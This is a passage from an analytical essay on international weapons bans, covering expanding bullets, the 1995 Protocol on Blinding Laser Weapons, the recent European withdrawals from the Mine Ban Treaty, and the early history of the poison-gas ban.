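These reasons fit the test of unnecessary suffering, which compares an injury with what the shooter needs to achieve. They do not fit the view that the wound is wrong in itself, since people who consider torture intrinsically wrong do not usually make an exception for the police. Much of the revulsion at expanding bullets seems to have been attached to the name "dum-dum". Abbenhuis (2026), in *When is a bullet too deadly to use?*, notes that the bullets became commonplace after 1899, while people kept using the word to denounce enemies and criminals.

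The distinction has become harder to draw as soldiers take on police work, such as freeing hostages or guarding crowded bases. Trobec notes that some states and lawyers now accept that armed forces may use expanding bullets in such operations.

### The American position and the International Criminal Court

The United States never joined the declaration. Its *Law of War Manual* says that expanding bullets are unlawful only if they are designed to cause superfluous injury, which is close to what Crozier proposed in 1899. A Pentagon review in 2013 concluded that the ban was not part of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The US Army then bought hollow-point ammunition, a common type of expanding bullet, for the pistol it adopted in 2017.

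Most other governments disagree. In *Expanding Bullets (Rule 77)*, part of their study of customary law for the Red Cross, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005) conclude that the ban binds all parties in international and civil wars. They found no state that claimed a right to use such bullets, except possibly the United States, whose practice they called ambiguous, though it is less ambiguous now.

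The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, the Rome Statute of 1998, repeats the 1899 description and makes using such bullets in international wars a war crime. In 2010 the court's members extended the crime to civil wars. They also recorded their understanding that using the bullets is a crime only when the purpose is to aggravate suffering or wounds uselessly. This protects soldiers who use them in a hostage rescue, for example, but it also means that a prosecutor has to prove the purpose as well as the type of bullet.

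The norm against expanding bullets has survived very well as a rule about ammunition. Armies do not generally issue hollow-point rifle bullets, even to fight enemies outside the declaration. Since armies adopted pointed bullets, however, the norm has done little to limit how badly rifles wound soldiers. Armies ignored the wording of the exploding-bullet rule, by contrast, but its narrower purpose survived because it required them to give up almost nothing.

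### How campaigners won the ban on blinding lasers

Militaries began using lasers in the 1960s to measure distance. A laser can also destroy sight. The eye focuses visible and near-infrared light onto the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. A strong beam can burn the retina in a fraction of a second, and binoculars make the injury worse because they gather more of the light.

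Louise Doswald-Beck, a Red Cross lawyer who took part in the negotiations, recounts the effort to ban blinding lasers in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973. It tried again with Switzerland in 1986 at an international Red Cross conference, where most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. Between 1989 and 1991 the Red Cross held four meetings of experts on lasers, eye injuries, psychology and law. Opponents of a ban asked whether it wasn't better to be blinded than killed. The experts replied with evidence on how severely sudden blindness affects people and how little doctors can do about it. In 1994 the Red Cross published a brochure that linked lasers to the soldiers blinded by gas in 1918, which helped the public picture an injury that hardly anyone had seen.

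At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, 25 states spoke for a ban and only the United States opposed it outright. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties a ban would create for legitimate lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit. American companies were by then developing several laser weapons. The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System, which soldiers would mount on an M16 rifle. The army described it as a weapon against optical equipment, but according to the army's own documents, it could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet.

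Two events in the spring made the danger seem closer. The Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser at an arms fair, and its leaflet said a major use was to injure enemy soldiers' eyes. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American programmes. At the end of July, 51 members of Congress asked the defence secretary, William Perry, to prohibit deliberate blinding.

The government reversed its position within weeks, though not in an orderly way. On 31 August the army awarded the first production contract for its laser rifle, under a programme that Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, put at $250 million. The next day Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind the naked eye permanently and would support negotiations to ban them. The army was ordered to stop the programme on 5 October. On 13 October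 a conference in Vienna adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, an addition to the 1980 convention on inhumane conventional weapons.

American officials gave several reasons. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that "there were no ascertainable military requirements" for it. More self-interestedly, the Pentagon also hoped to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading. American troops depended heavily on pilots and trained gunners, so they had much to lose if every army bought cheap blinding lasers.

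Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) concluded from interviews with people who worked on the American programmes that the weapons had very limited military value. Smoke and dust weaken the beam, and it travels only in a straight line. Human Rights Watch, as a campaign group, had a reason to say this, and some officers disagreed. Peters (1996), also titled *Blinding Laser Weapons*, quotes military studies that called such lasers highly effective. But the army had sent two earlier laser weapons to the Gulf War and used neither.

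### What the Protocol bans and permits

Article 1 prohibits the parties from using laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye, or an eye with glasses or contact lenses, and from transferring such weapons to anyone. The ban applies even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions. During the negotiations, the French delegate took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second use. The Red Cross then persuaded the delegates to spell out that one blinding function was enough.

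| Laser | Status under the Protocol |
|---|---|
| Weapon designed, even partly, to blind the naked eye permanently | Unlawful to use or transfer; lawful to develop, make and keep |
| Dazzler, which overwhelms a person's sight for a short time | Lawful, with precautions against permanent harm |
| Rangefinder or target marker | Lawful, even if it blinds someone incidentally |
| Weapon against cameras and other sensors | Lawful, with the same precautions |
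| Weapon aimed at a person looking through binoculars | Disputed |
| High-energy weapon that burns drones | Lawful, with the same precautions |

The dispute over binoculars arises because Article 3 exempts incidental blinding by lasers used "against optical equipment". A laser can disable a camera without injuring anyone's eyes, but it passes through binoculars and burns the eyes of the person using them. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could honestly call that injury incidental. The article's wording is less clear than her argument suggests, and Arkin describes the exemption as a loophole that the United States insisted on.

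American and British negotiators also feared that soldiers might face war crimes charges for accidentally blinding someone with a rangefinder. The final text therefore makes governments responsible for taking "all feasible precautions", including training. A German delegate had objected that the conference should worry more about the victims than about soldiers facing charges.

A laser dazzler that temporarily impairs a driver's vision at 300 metres may permanently injure his eyes at 30. The beam spreads as it travels, so at a tenth of the distance its light can be up to about 100 times as intense. Some newer dazzlers measure the distance and cut their power when someone is too close.

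The Protocol defines permanent blindness as an incurable loss of sight that leaves vision no better than 20/200. A person with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet from something that others can see from 200 feet away. An eye specialist warned the delegates that this test measures blurring, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. The delegates kept the test because they had no other internationally recognised measure.

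The Protocol does not provide for inspections. Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four replied that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. An Austrian proposal that the parties at least consult one another about problems was also dropped for lack of time.

The first attempt to narrow the ban came almost at once. On 1 November 1995, according to Peters, an American army lawyer wrote that the parties had meant to forbid only the mass blinding of soldiers, not the blinding of individuals. Perry rejected this reading in May 1996.

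### Compliance since 1995

The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law lists 110 parties to the Protocol as of July 2024, including China, Russia and, since 2009, the United States. Norinco appears to have withdrawn its laser from sale after the conference. In 2017 the members of the International Criminal Court made the use of blinding lasers a war crime for states that accept the amendment. Since the ban, there has been no publicly confirmed battlefield use by an army of a laser designed to blind permanently.

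There have been many disputed incidents, most of them outside war:

- In April 1997 a Canadian helicopter was photographing a Russian merchant ship near the Canadian–American border when something injured the eyes of its pilot and of an American naval officer on board. The Pentagon found the officer's injury consistent with a laser but could not prove where the beam had come from.
- In 2018 the United States said that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured two of its airmen. China denied it.
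- In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding sailors with a green laser. China said its crew had used hand-held devices to measure speed and distance.
- In 2025 Germany accused a Chinese warship of aiming a laser at one of its aircraft over the Red Sea, which China denied. Britain said that a Russian ship had shone lasers at its pilots near Scotland.

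None of these cases proves a violation, because an investigator would need to know what the designers intended, and a retinal burn shows only that the light was strong enough to cause it. The incidents do suggest that states feel free to use lasers that may frighten or dazzle a crew as long as they can deny wanting to blind anyone.

Recent military interest has mostly been in much stronger lasers that destroy drones. Israel said in 2025 that it had shot down enemy drones with lasers in combat. At the end of that year, its forces received the first operational Iron Beam, a larger laser for stopping rockets and drones. Britain plans to fit a laser called DragonFire to a warship in 2027 and estimates that a shot will cost about £10, far less than a missile.

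These weapons burn a hole in the drone or damage its camera. They are lawful because they are not designed to blind people, though stray or reflected light could injure a pilot or bystander a long way off. Drones have also made eyes less attractive targets. The operator watches a screen, often from several kilometres away, so an enemy who wants to block his view has to attack the camera. Technology has made the lasers that the Protocol permits more valuable by a much larger margin than the ones it forbids.

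### A ban by construction and a ban by purpose

Defining a banned bullet by its construction makes the ban easy to check, because anyone who captures a cartridge can cut it open. This helps to explain why Germany's complaint about the revolver bullet had an effect in 1914. Morrow argues that each side of a treaty must know what the other will count as a violation, which favours definitions of this kind. But a ban defined this way doesn't cover a weapon that is built differently and causes the same wound.

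A definition by purpose can cover devices that do not exist yet. The Red Cross advised against describing the forbidden laser technically, partly because negotiating a technical description would have taken too long, so the text applies at any wavelength or power. The weakness of such a definition is that outsiders have difficulty establishing a device's purpose. Norinco revealed the purpose of its laser in a sales leaflet, and Human Rights Watch learned much about the American laser from an army legal review that it obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. A more secretive government could build the same device, call it a sensor weapon and leave no such evidence.

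Negotiators could also have defined the forbidden act by its effect on the body, as the Swiss draft on bullets did. The Red Cross proposed a simple ban on blinding as a method of warfare, which would have been closest to the moral objection. Several governments were ready to ban blinding with lasers but would not accept a ban on blinding weapons without specifying the type of weapon. In 1868, 1899 and 1995, the delegates worded the bans so that they did not cover weapons most of their own armies relied on.

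Whether it is better to ban a weapon by its construction or by its purpose depends on what can change. If armies can easily find another way to cause the injury, a ban by construction will probably stop preventing it, even while everyone obeys the ban. If the same device has many lawful uses, a ban by purpose is hard to enforce without inspections or leaks. For bullets, a measured limit on energy would have been better than either ban, but only if armies had agreed to give up some of their rifles.

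### Banning a weapon before anyone uses it

Doswald-Beck calls the Protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that armies had not yet used in battle. This is roughly right, although Britain had put dazzling lasers on some of its warships in the early 1980s, and American intelligence thought it highly probable that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq War.

Early bans are hard to win. Campaigners have no victims to point to, so they invoke the horror of an older weapon, as the Red Cross did with gas. Drafters may also misjudge how the technology will develop. Defenders of early regulation, thinking of the current dispute over autonomous weapons, reply that even a flawed ban can make a better one easier to win later. The 1868 declaration did not cover the dum-dum, but critics could argue that the bullet violated the declaration's spirit, which helped them in 1899.

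The defenders also cite bombing from the air. In 1899 the Hague conference banned it for five years, when it could only be done from balloons that nobody could steer accurately. By 1907 several powers had better aircraft and would not renew the ban. An Italian pilot dropped bombs in Libya in 1911, and in both world wars air forces bombed cities. Detailed treaty rules on air attacks came only in 1977. The ban failed as soon as bombing became useful, but the defenders argue that it still helped by preserving the objection to bombing civilians. That may be true, but it is difficult to test because almost any later rule can count as a descendant of an earlier one.

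The bombing case supports the objection that the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers have lasted because states gave up so little by accepting them. Most of the states that banned expanding bullets did not use them, and pointed bullets soon let armies inflict similar wounds without breaking the rule. The Pentagon could find no military need to blind people, and under the laser ban it could still use rangefinders and dazzlers and attack sensors.

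The objection does not explain everything. The United States gave up a weapon that its army had just ordered, and Britain withheld expanding bullets from the Boers when no treaty required it to. In both cases the military stakes were modest, and public revulsion seems to have tipped the decision. But Britain refused to join the ban while it thought the bullets essential to its colonial wars, and it joined only after it had stopped planning to use them.

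## What happens when the threat grows: landmines

Antipersonnel mines explode when a person steps on them or comes close. Most armies already had them when campaigners set out to ban them, and some states were counting on them to slow an invasion. The 1997 ban therefore required a larger sacrifice than the ban on blinding lasers, which hardly any army had. For about 25 years, the mine ban seemed to be working. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the states nearest to Russia began to reconsider, and by the end of February 2026 five of them had left the treaty.

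### What the Mine Ban Treaty requires

United Nations talks on mines in the mid-1990s required every state's agreement and produced only modest limits. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed them by inviting governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later to sign a complete ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, on 3 and 4 December 1997. The treaty came into force in March 1999.

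Each party promises "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. It must destroy its stocks within four years, though it may keep a small number for training, and clear its minefields within ten years, a deadline the other parties can extend. No state may join with reservations. Unlike the declarations of 1868 and 1899, the treaty binds a party even against an enemy that never joined and is laying mines.

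The treaty defines the weapon by its trigger. It allows a charge that a soldier sets off by wire or remote control, even if the charge is otherwise identical to a mine that its victim sets off. It also allows antivehicle mines. Armies could therefore keep much of what they wanted from a minefield, just as they kept rangefinders and dazzlers under the laser ban.

Article 20 of the Ottawa Convention lets a party withdraw if it gives six months' notice and fully explains its reasons. Sean Watts, a law professor at West Point, notes in the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Mine Convention Withdrawals* (2025) that an early draft also required extraordinary events that endangered the state's supreme interests, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The final text doesn't require the reasons to be good. But if the state is in an armed conflict when the six months run out,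 its withdrawal has no effect until the conflict ends, so a government that wants to use mines in a war has to complete its withdrawal before the war starts.

### Two claims against mines

Campaigners argued that mines harm civilians indiscriminately. Mines explode under soldiers and children alike, and they can stay live for decades. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) still describes mines as "inherently indiscriminate weapons".

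Campaigners also argued that mines have little military value. A 1996 Red Cross study of 26 conflicts found no evidence that antipersonnel mines were indispensable or highly valuable, and a 2004 update reached the same conclusion. Fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition forces in the Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible as well as humane.

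A government that believed mines had little military value and harmed civilians for years could ban them without asking much of its army. But the two claims depend on different evidence. If minefields stop an offensive, that counts against the claim about military value but doesn't weaken the claim about civilians, because a mine that helped stop a regiment can still maim a farmer ten years later. Only a safer mine could weaken that claim. In the 1960s, engineers developed mines that destroy or disable themselves, but the treaty's drafters banned those as well because too many failed to do so.

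### What the norm achieved

Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, records that 94 parties have destroyed their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Over 50 states once produced antipersonnel mines. The report lists 12 that still do or have not ruled it out, and only four of them seem to be actively producing or developing mines. According to Global Rift, 99 states had mined land in 1999 and 57 did in 2024.

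The campaign's yearly counts of people killed and injured fell steeply at first, then rose again:

| Year | Recorded casualties, as first published |
|---|---|
| 1999 | about 9,000 |
| 2013 | about 3,300 |
| 2016 | about 8,600 |
| 2020 | about 7,100 |
| 2023 | about 5,800 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

These totals are a rough guide to the ban's effect because they include people hurt by unexploded shells and homemade mines, miss unrecorded cases, and rise and fall with the world's wars. Casualties known to come from factory-made antipersonnel mines are closer to what the treaty was meant to prevent. They tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540, the most since 2011.

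*Landmine Monitor 2026*, published in November, found at least 6,929 casualties in 2025. That is 10% more than the year before, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by MAG, a British mine-clearance charity. About 84% of the casualties were civilians. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar, where both sides in a civil war lay mines, and 1,602 in Syria, where refugees are returning to mined land. Together the two countries account for half of the world total, and neither has joined the treaty. The European withdrawals did not cause the rise, because the earliest took effect in the last days of 2025.

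The norm also seems to have influenced states outside the treaty. The United States never joined, saying it needed mines to defend South Korea. Yet Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that it produced no new antipersonnel mines, used them only in an isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until 2024. Stigma probably explains part of this restraint. But American forces rarely had to hold a long front against an invading army in those years, and the United States insisted on an exception for Korea, where they might have had to. India and Pakistan, also outside the treaty, laid mines on a very large scale along their border when they came close to war in 2001–02.

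### The exits

Lithuania had already left a similar treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Some of these bombs fail to explode and then act much like mines. Parliament voted to withdraw in 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Defence officials cited, among other reasons, the need to deter an invasion and to fight alongside allies that use these weapons. They also complained that other states had not joined, which is an argument from reciprocity.

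Twelve days later, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They wanted to show that their countries "can use every necessary measure to defend our territory and freedom". Finland's prime minister made a similar recommendation in April. Lithuania's parliament voted 107 to none to leave, and Finland's voted 157 to 18.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and left on 27 December. Finland's withdrawal took effect in January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. In its notice, Estonia attributed its decision to "exceptional circumstances" caused by Russia's war against Ukraine. All five governments promised to keep obeying the general law of war, which forbids attacks that do not distinguish between soldiers and civilians.

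The ban on wartime withdrawal probably hastened the five states' departure. A policy brief from ICDS, an Estonian defence research centre, argues that they had watched Ukraine's difficulties and wanted to leave while they legally could. The clause should make the norm more durable once a war has begun, but it gives frightened governments a reason to abandon the norm in peacetime, perhaps years before they need to.

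The five governments faced little beyond criticism for leaving. The UN secretary-general said he was gravely concerned, and 101 Nobel laureates, including the former Polish president Lech Wałęsa, warned against the withdrawals. In the final report of their annual meeting in December 2025, the parties expressed "regret". New Zealand, also speaking for four Latin American states, complained that this was too weak. Canada, which had led the campaign for the treaty and leads NATO's force in Latvia, also regretted the withdrawals but blamed Russia for them.

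Some of the five are now preparing to make mines. Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) reports that the Finnish Defence Forces want to buy a million mines from domestic manufacturers for about €100 million, with production starting in 2028. Finland finished destroying a stockpile of the same size in 2015. Poland also plans large-scale production, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). The Baltic states intend to lay antipersonnel mines only if fighting breaks out. Although all five have withdrawn from the mine ban, none is among the governments that the 2026 Monitor found using mines.

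### Ukraine and the United States

Ukraine joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2005 and still holds old stocks of mines that it should have destroyed by 2010. Human Rights Watch says that Ukrainian forces have used antipersonnel mines since 2022. In 2024 the government told the other parties to the treaty that it was fully complying and had opened criminal investigations into alleged use by its own troops. Late that year the United States announced that it would supply Ukraine with antipersonnel mines, and Ukraine accepted them.

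In June 2025 President Zelensky signed a decree to withdraw Ukraine from the treaty. The war prevented a withdrawal from taking effect, so in July Ukraine notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty instead. Its foreign ministry argued that the present circumstances "did not exist and could not have been foreseen" when Ukraine joined. It also complained that Russia's mass use of mines created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". This change from investigation to suspension is better evidence of the norm's failure than the earlier violations.

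The legal case for suspension is weak. International law allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but ICDS points out that this treaty exists to restrain mine use in war, so the outbreak of a war can hardly count as such a change. Ukraine also cannot claim that Russia broke the treaty first, because Russia never joined it. The other parties declared in December 2025 that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They asked Ukraine to keep working with them and imposed no penalty.

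In the same week, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded the Biden administration's limits on mines. His memorandum removed the geographic restrictions and let senior commanders decide when to use "non-persistent" mines, which are supposed to stop working after a set time. The treaty bans these too. The United States had already weakened its restraint under Biden, who sent mines to Ukraine and presented the transfer as a limited exception.

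### Why the norm gave way

The simplest explanation is that moral objections only weakly restrain a government that fears for its country's survival. Nagel allowed that an absolute prohibition might become unbearable in such a case. The five governments accepted that the moral argument had force but left the treaty anyway, and they didn't need to show that mines had become less harmful to civilians. Finland acknowledged the treaty's humanitarian benefits in its proposal to withdraw.

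It is less clear how strongly they objected to landmines in the first place. They joined the treaty between 2003 and 2012, when, as Watts observes, none of them seemed to face an imminent invasion and the Baltic states and Poland had recently joined NATO. Finland, which shares a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, was one of the last countries in Europe to join the treaty. Some of these governments may have signed mainly to stay in good standing with their allies. If so, their departure is evidence about states that only weakly supported an abhorrence norm, and a more committed state might have stayed.

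Another explanation is that the norm failed where the feared enemy was never bound by it. This fits the map very well. Eight parties to the treaty shared a land border with Russia:

| Party | Joined | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1998 | Party |
| Lithuania | 2003 | Left in December 2025 |
| Belarus | 2003 | Party |
| Estonia | 2004 | Left in December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | Left in December 2025 |
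| Ukraine | 2005 | Claims to have suspended the treaty |
| Finland | 2012 | Left in January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | Left in February 2026 |

Of the eight, only Norway and Belarus, which is Russia's ally, have neither left the treaty nor claimed to suspend it. But Russia was already outside the treaty when all eight joined, so its absence cannot explain why the others changed their minds in 2025. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made an attack on them seem much more likely. Russia's absence may explain why that fear damaged the treaty so much, because the treaty did not require the same restraint from Russia and gave them no way to complain when Russia laid mines.

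Some members of the treaty have rivals that are also members. Greece and Turkey joined on the same day in September 2003, and both have stayed through several later crises, although Greece has still not destroyed all its stocks. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, another member, of laying new mines along their disputed border, which Cambodia denied. Thailand pursued the matter through the treaty's procedures, and no one has confirmed that it laid mines in response. These cases suggest that an abhorrence norm benefits from some reciprocity. But Greece, Turkey and Thailand did not face invasion by a much larger neighbour, so it is unclear whether they stayed in the treaty because their rivals were also bound by it or because the threat was smaller.

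The war may also have persuaded governments that mines are more useful than campaigners had claimed. In 2023 Russia's fortified line in southern Ukraine, more than 800 kilometres long with dense minefields, helped defeat a Ukrainian offensive. Watts explains that mines work mainly by slowing attackers and steering them to where the defender can shoot them. He thinks this is especially valuable to thinly spread troops facing Russia's massed infantry attacks.

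However, much of that evidence concerns minefields in general, and the treaty never banned antivehicle mines. Garbino and Anctil Avoine, in *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?*, write that regular armies use antipersonnel mines mostly to stop enemy engineers from removing antivehicle mines. They consider the extra benefit marginal because a modern army can breach or bypass a minefield that nobody is covering with fire. Lawful charges fired by wire can also serve some of the same purposes. Shortly before the withdrawals, military leaders in Estonia and Latvia said that antipersonnel mines were not necessary.

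In its proposal to withdraw, Finland described the military significance of antipersonnel mines as "largely the same as before joining the Ottawa Treaty". Finland had thought mines important before it joined, which is partly why it joined so late. The wording therefore suggests that Finnish planners had never accepted the claim that mines have low military value, so they did not need evidence from the war to reject it. Opponents of withdrawal instead quote the wording as an admission that nothing new justified leaving.

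A government can have reason to leave the treaty when war becomes more likely, even if mines would be no more useful in a war than before. Suppose it thinks that mines would bring it 400 points of benefit in a war, after subtracting the harm to its own civilians, and that leaving the treaty would do 40 points of damage to its standing. If the chance of war is 5%, the expected benefit is 0.05 × 400 = 20 points, which is less than the damage, so it stays. If the chance rises to 20%, the expected benefit is 80 points, so it leaves.

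But if the government believes, as campaigners had asked governments to, that the harm to civilians outweighs the military benefit, the 400 becomes a negative number, and no increase in the chance of war makes leaving worthwhile. The exits therefore suggest that these governments either never believed the harm outweighed the benefit or came to value an extra means of defence much more once they could imagine losing the war.

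Governments may also have left the treaty to signal that they would do whatever was necessary to deter an attack. Garbino and Anctil Avoine think this was the main motive, and the ministers called the decision a clear message in their statement. On this account, the stigma attached to mines made the signal more convincing, because a government that gives up a respected humanitarian commitment appears more determined than one that buys more artillery.

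The evidence best supports a combination of these explanations. Rising fear explains when the five states left the treaty, and Russia's position outside it helps explain why the withdrawals happened where they did. New battlefield evidence seems to have mattered less, although it made leaving easier to defend. The moral objection did not stop any of the five, but they felt it enough to promise restraint in using mines.

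### The parties that stayed

Defenders of the treaty reply that most parties stayed. It had at most 167 members before the exits and has 162 now. The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon joined in 2025 and 2026, while the treaty was under its greatest strain. Armed groups have recently laid mines in ten member states, including Colombia, Mali and Nigeria, and none of the ten has left.

Counting the parties exaggerates the norm's strength, because most of them give up very little by staying. The Marshall Islands has no army and no land border, and the United States is responsible for its defence. Governments fighting insurgents often need to move freely through the countryside and have less use for minefields than their opponents do. They also could not complete a withdrawal during an armed conflict. Lebanon is a better example of the norm's strength, since it borders Israel, which has not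 joined, and has been through repeated wars. It has also spent decades clearing mines and unexploded cluster munitions from its farmland, so it has firmer evidence of the harm than the Nordic and Baltic governments have had recently.

Norway matters more to the argument than any of the new members. It helped lead the 1997 negotiations, shares a border of about 200 kilometres with Russia, and has stayed in the treaty. We would expect this if stronger moral commitment makes a norm last longer under threat. But Norway's border with Russia is short, Arctic and hard to invade across, so Norway also gives up less by staying than Finland would.

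In 2026, members of the Danish, Norwegian and Swedish parliaments also called for withdrawal from the treaty banning landmines. Danish opposition parties had already proposed this in December 2025, calling the ban naïve in present conditions. The foreign minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, replied that there was nothing naïve about wanting an international order in which the rules of war apply.

In an article published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, the heads of the Danish, Finnish, Norwegian and Swedish Red Cross societies argued for staying in the treaty. Supporters of withdrawal say that different legal obligations make it harder for allies to fight together. The Red Cross leaders answer that NATO has long managed such differences, and that most of its members, including Britain, Germany and Canada, are still parties. They also cite a Danish Red Cross survey in which 70%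 of Danes wanted antipersonnel mines prohibited. That figure is encouraging for the norm, but Denmark has no land border with Russia, so the lopsided vote in Finland is a better guide to what politicians do when they feel threatened.

Like the campaigners of the 1990s, the four leaders defend the ban on both grounds. They describe the harm to civilians, then argue that mines are outdated and work badly in deep snow and ice. The second argument may persuade a defence ministry, but it also gives the ministry a reason to reconsider whenever its generals change their minds about how well mines work, which Rasmussen's reply does not depend on.

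## Whether military value explains the record better: poison gas and the wider comparison

Arguments about landmines keep coming back to how useful they are, as did the arguments about bullets and lasers. This suggests a simpler explanation, that a ban survives when states give up little by accepting it and fails once they need the weapon, whether campaigners appeal to self-interest or to conscience. Lena Trabucco of the University of Copenhagen writes in an essay for the Hoover Institution that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse when it becomes central to military power.

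Poison gas is a good test because it had real military value and governments condemned it as barbarous while threatening to use it in retaliation.

### What makes a weapon easy to ban

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, compared attempts to regulate weapons from poison to nuclear bombs. He identified six traits that affect the outcome:

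- **Effectiveness.** States rarely give up a weapon that wins wars or reaches enemies whom other weapons cannot reach. Incendiary weapons inflict terrible burns, but they can reach soldiers inside bunkers, and governments have agreed only to limit their use near civilians.
- **Novelty.** The record is mixed. States were willing to restrict aerial bombing when it was new, but not submarines.
- **Deployment.** Once armies have bought a weapon and trained with it, they resist a ban, though campaigners may wear them down over decades.
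- **Medical compatibility.** A ban is easier to win if army hospitals cannot treat the wounds by their usual methods, as with fragments that do not show up on X-rays.
- **Disruptiveness.** Powerful states and classes try to ban weapons that threaten their position, and usually fail. The crossbow, which let a commoner kill a knight, was in wide use within decades of the Church's ban.
- **Notoriety.** Public disgust helps, whether it arises by itself or campaigners cultivate it.

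Watts admits that politics, culture and religion may matter more than any of these traits, and that the traits can conflict. Poison, for example, is disruptive, which should make it hard to ban, but people loathe it and doctors struggle to treat it, which should make it easier. Because he doesn't say how much weight each trait carries, his scheme can explain almost any outcome afterwards but is less useful for prediction.

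The law professor Rebecca Crootof looked only at bans. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, lists eight factors, which imply that a ban is more likely to succeed if:

1. the weapon causes unnecessary suffering;
2. it is inherently indiscriminate;
3. it has not proved its military usefulness;
4. armies have other ways of doing the same job;
5. the ban is narrow and clear;
6. earlier rules already cover the weapon or similar ones;
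7. campaigners and the public support the ban;
8. many states join, including those that make or use the weapon.

In a Lawfare post that combines her list with Watts's, she adds that people should already understand the weapon well and be able to compare it to older ones.

Neither list includes the victim's ability to retaliate. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, add it to a scheme in which arms control has to be both desirable and feasible. It is desirable when states find a weapon's horribleness greater than its military value. Its feasibility depends on whether states can agree on a clear limit, keep to it and check on one another, and on how many of them have to cooperate. They consider military value the most important part of desirability, but not the only one.

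Scharre and Lamberth also claim that "the fear of enemy reprisal", not international opprobrium, restrains armies in the heat of war. They mean retaliation in general, not only reprisal in the legal sense. In the First World War, for instance, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing the Germans they caught with it. Scharre and Lamberth later soften the claim, writing that a state may be held back by either fear of the enemy's response or "internal norms of appropriateness". Only the softer claim implies that norms might restrain an army whose enemy cannot retaliate.

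### The gas ban from 1899 to 1925

In 1899 the delegates at The Hague banned projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. No army yet had a useful shell of this kind. Captain Alfred Mahan, an American delegate, opposed the ban. Watts quotes him as saying that people had always called new weapons barbarous but had eventually adopted them.

The First World War soon bore him out. France tried tear gas grenades in August 1914, and Germany fired shells filled with irritants at the British in October and at the Russians in January. None had much effect. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine into the Allied lines. Scharre and Lamberth put the number of French troops killed or injured at 6,000. When the Allies protested, Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles.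 Its wording did, but the Hague rules also banned poison without mentioning projectiles, and Germany had already fired gas shells.

Britain released its own chlorine at Loos five months later, and both sides were soon firing gas shells openly. The norm survived neither a new technology nor an enemy's defection. Watts mentions a more favorable reading, in which the ban and the criticism it attracted delayed the use of gas for a considerable time. The delay is weak evidence of restraint, because Germany spent part of that time trying gases that did not work.

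Armies fired about 66 million gas shells during the First World War. Gas injured more than a million soldiers but killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead. It killed few soldiers who had good masks. Generals learned from the war that gas would make fighting more miserable for everyone without deciding the result.

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas and germ weapons in war. Its text relies on moral opinion, describing the use of gas as "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world". Many governments joined on condition of reciprocity. France, for example, declared that the Protocol bound it only towards other parties, and would cease to bind it towards any enemy whose forces or allies used gas. Britain and the Soviet Union made similar declarations. Between the major powers, the Protocol therefore amounted to a promise not to use gas first. It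 also let them manufacture and store gas, which they needed to threaten retaliation.

### Restraint between the great powers, 1939–45

Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas during the Second World War. They bombed one another's cities or approved of allies who did, yet they hardly used gas in battle.

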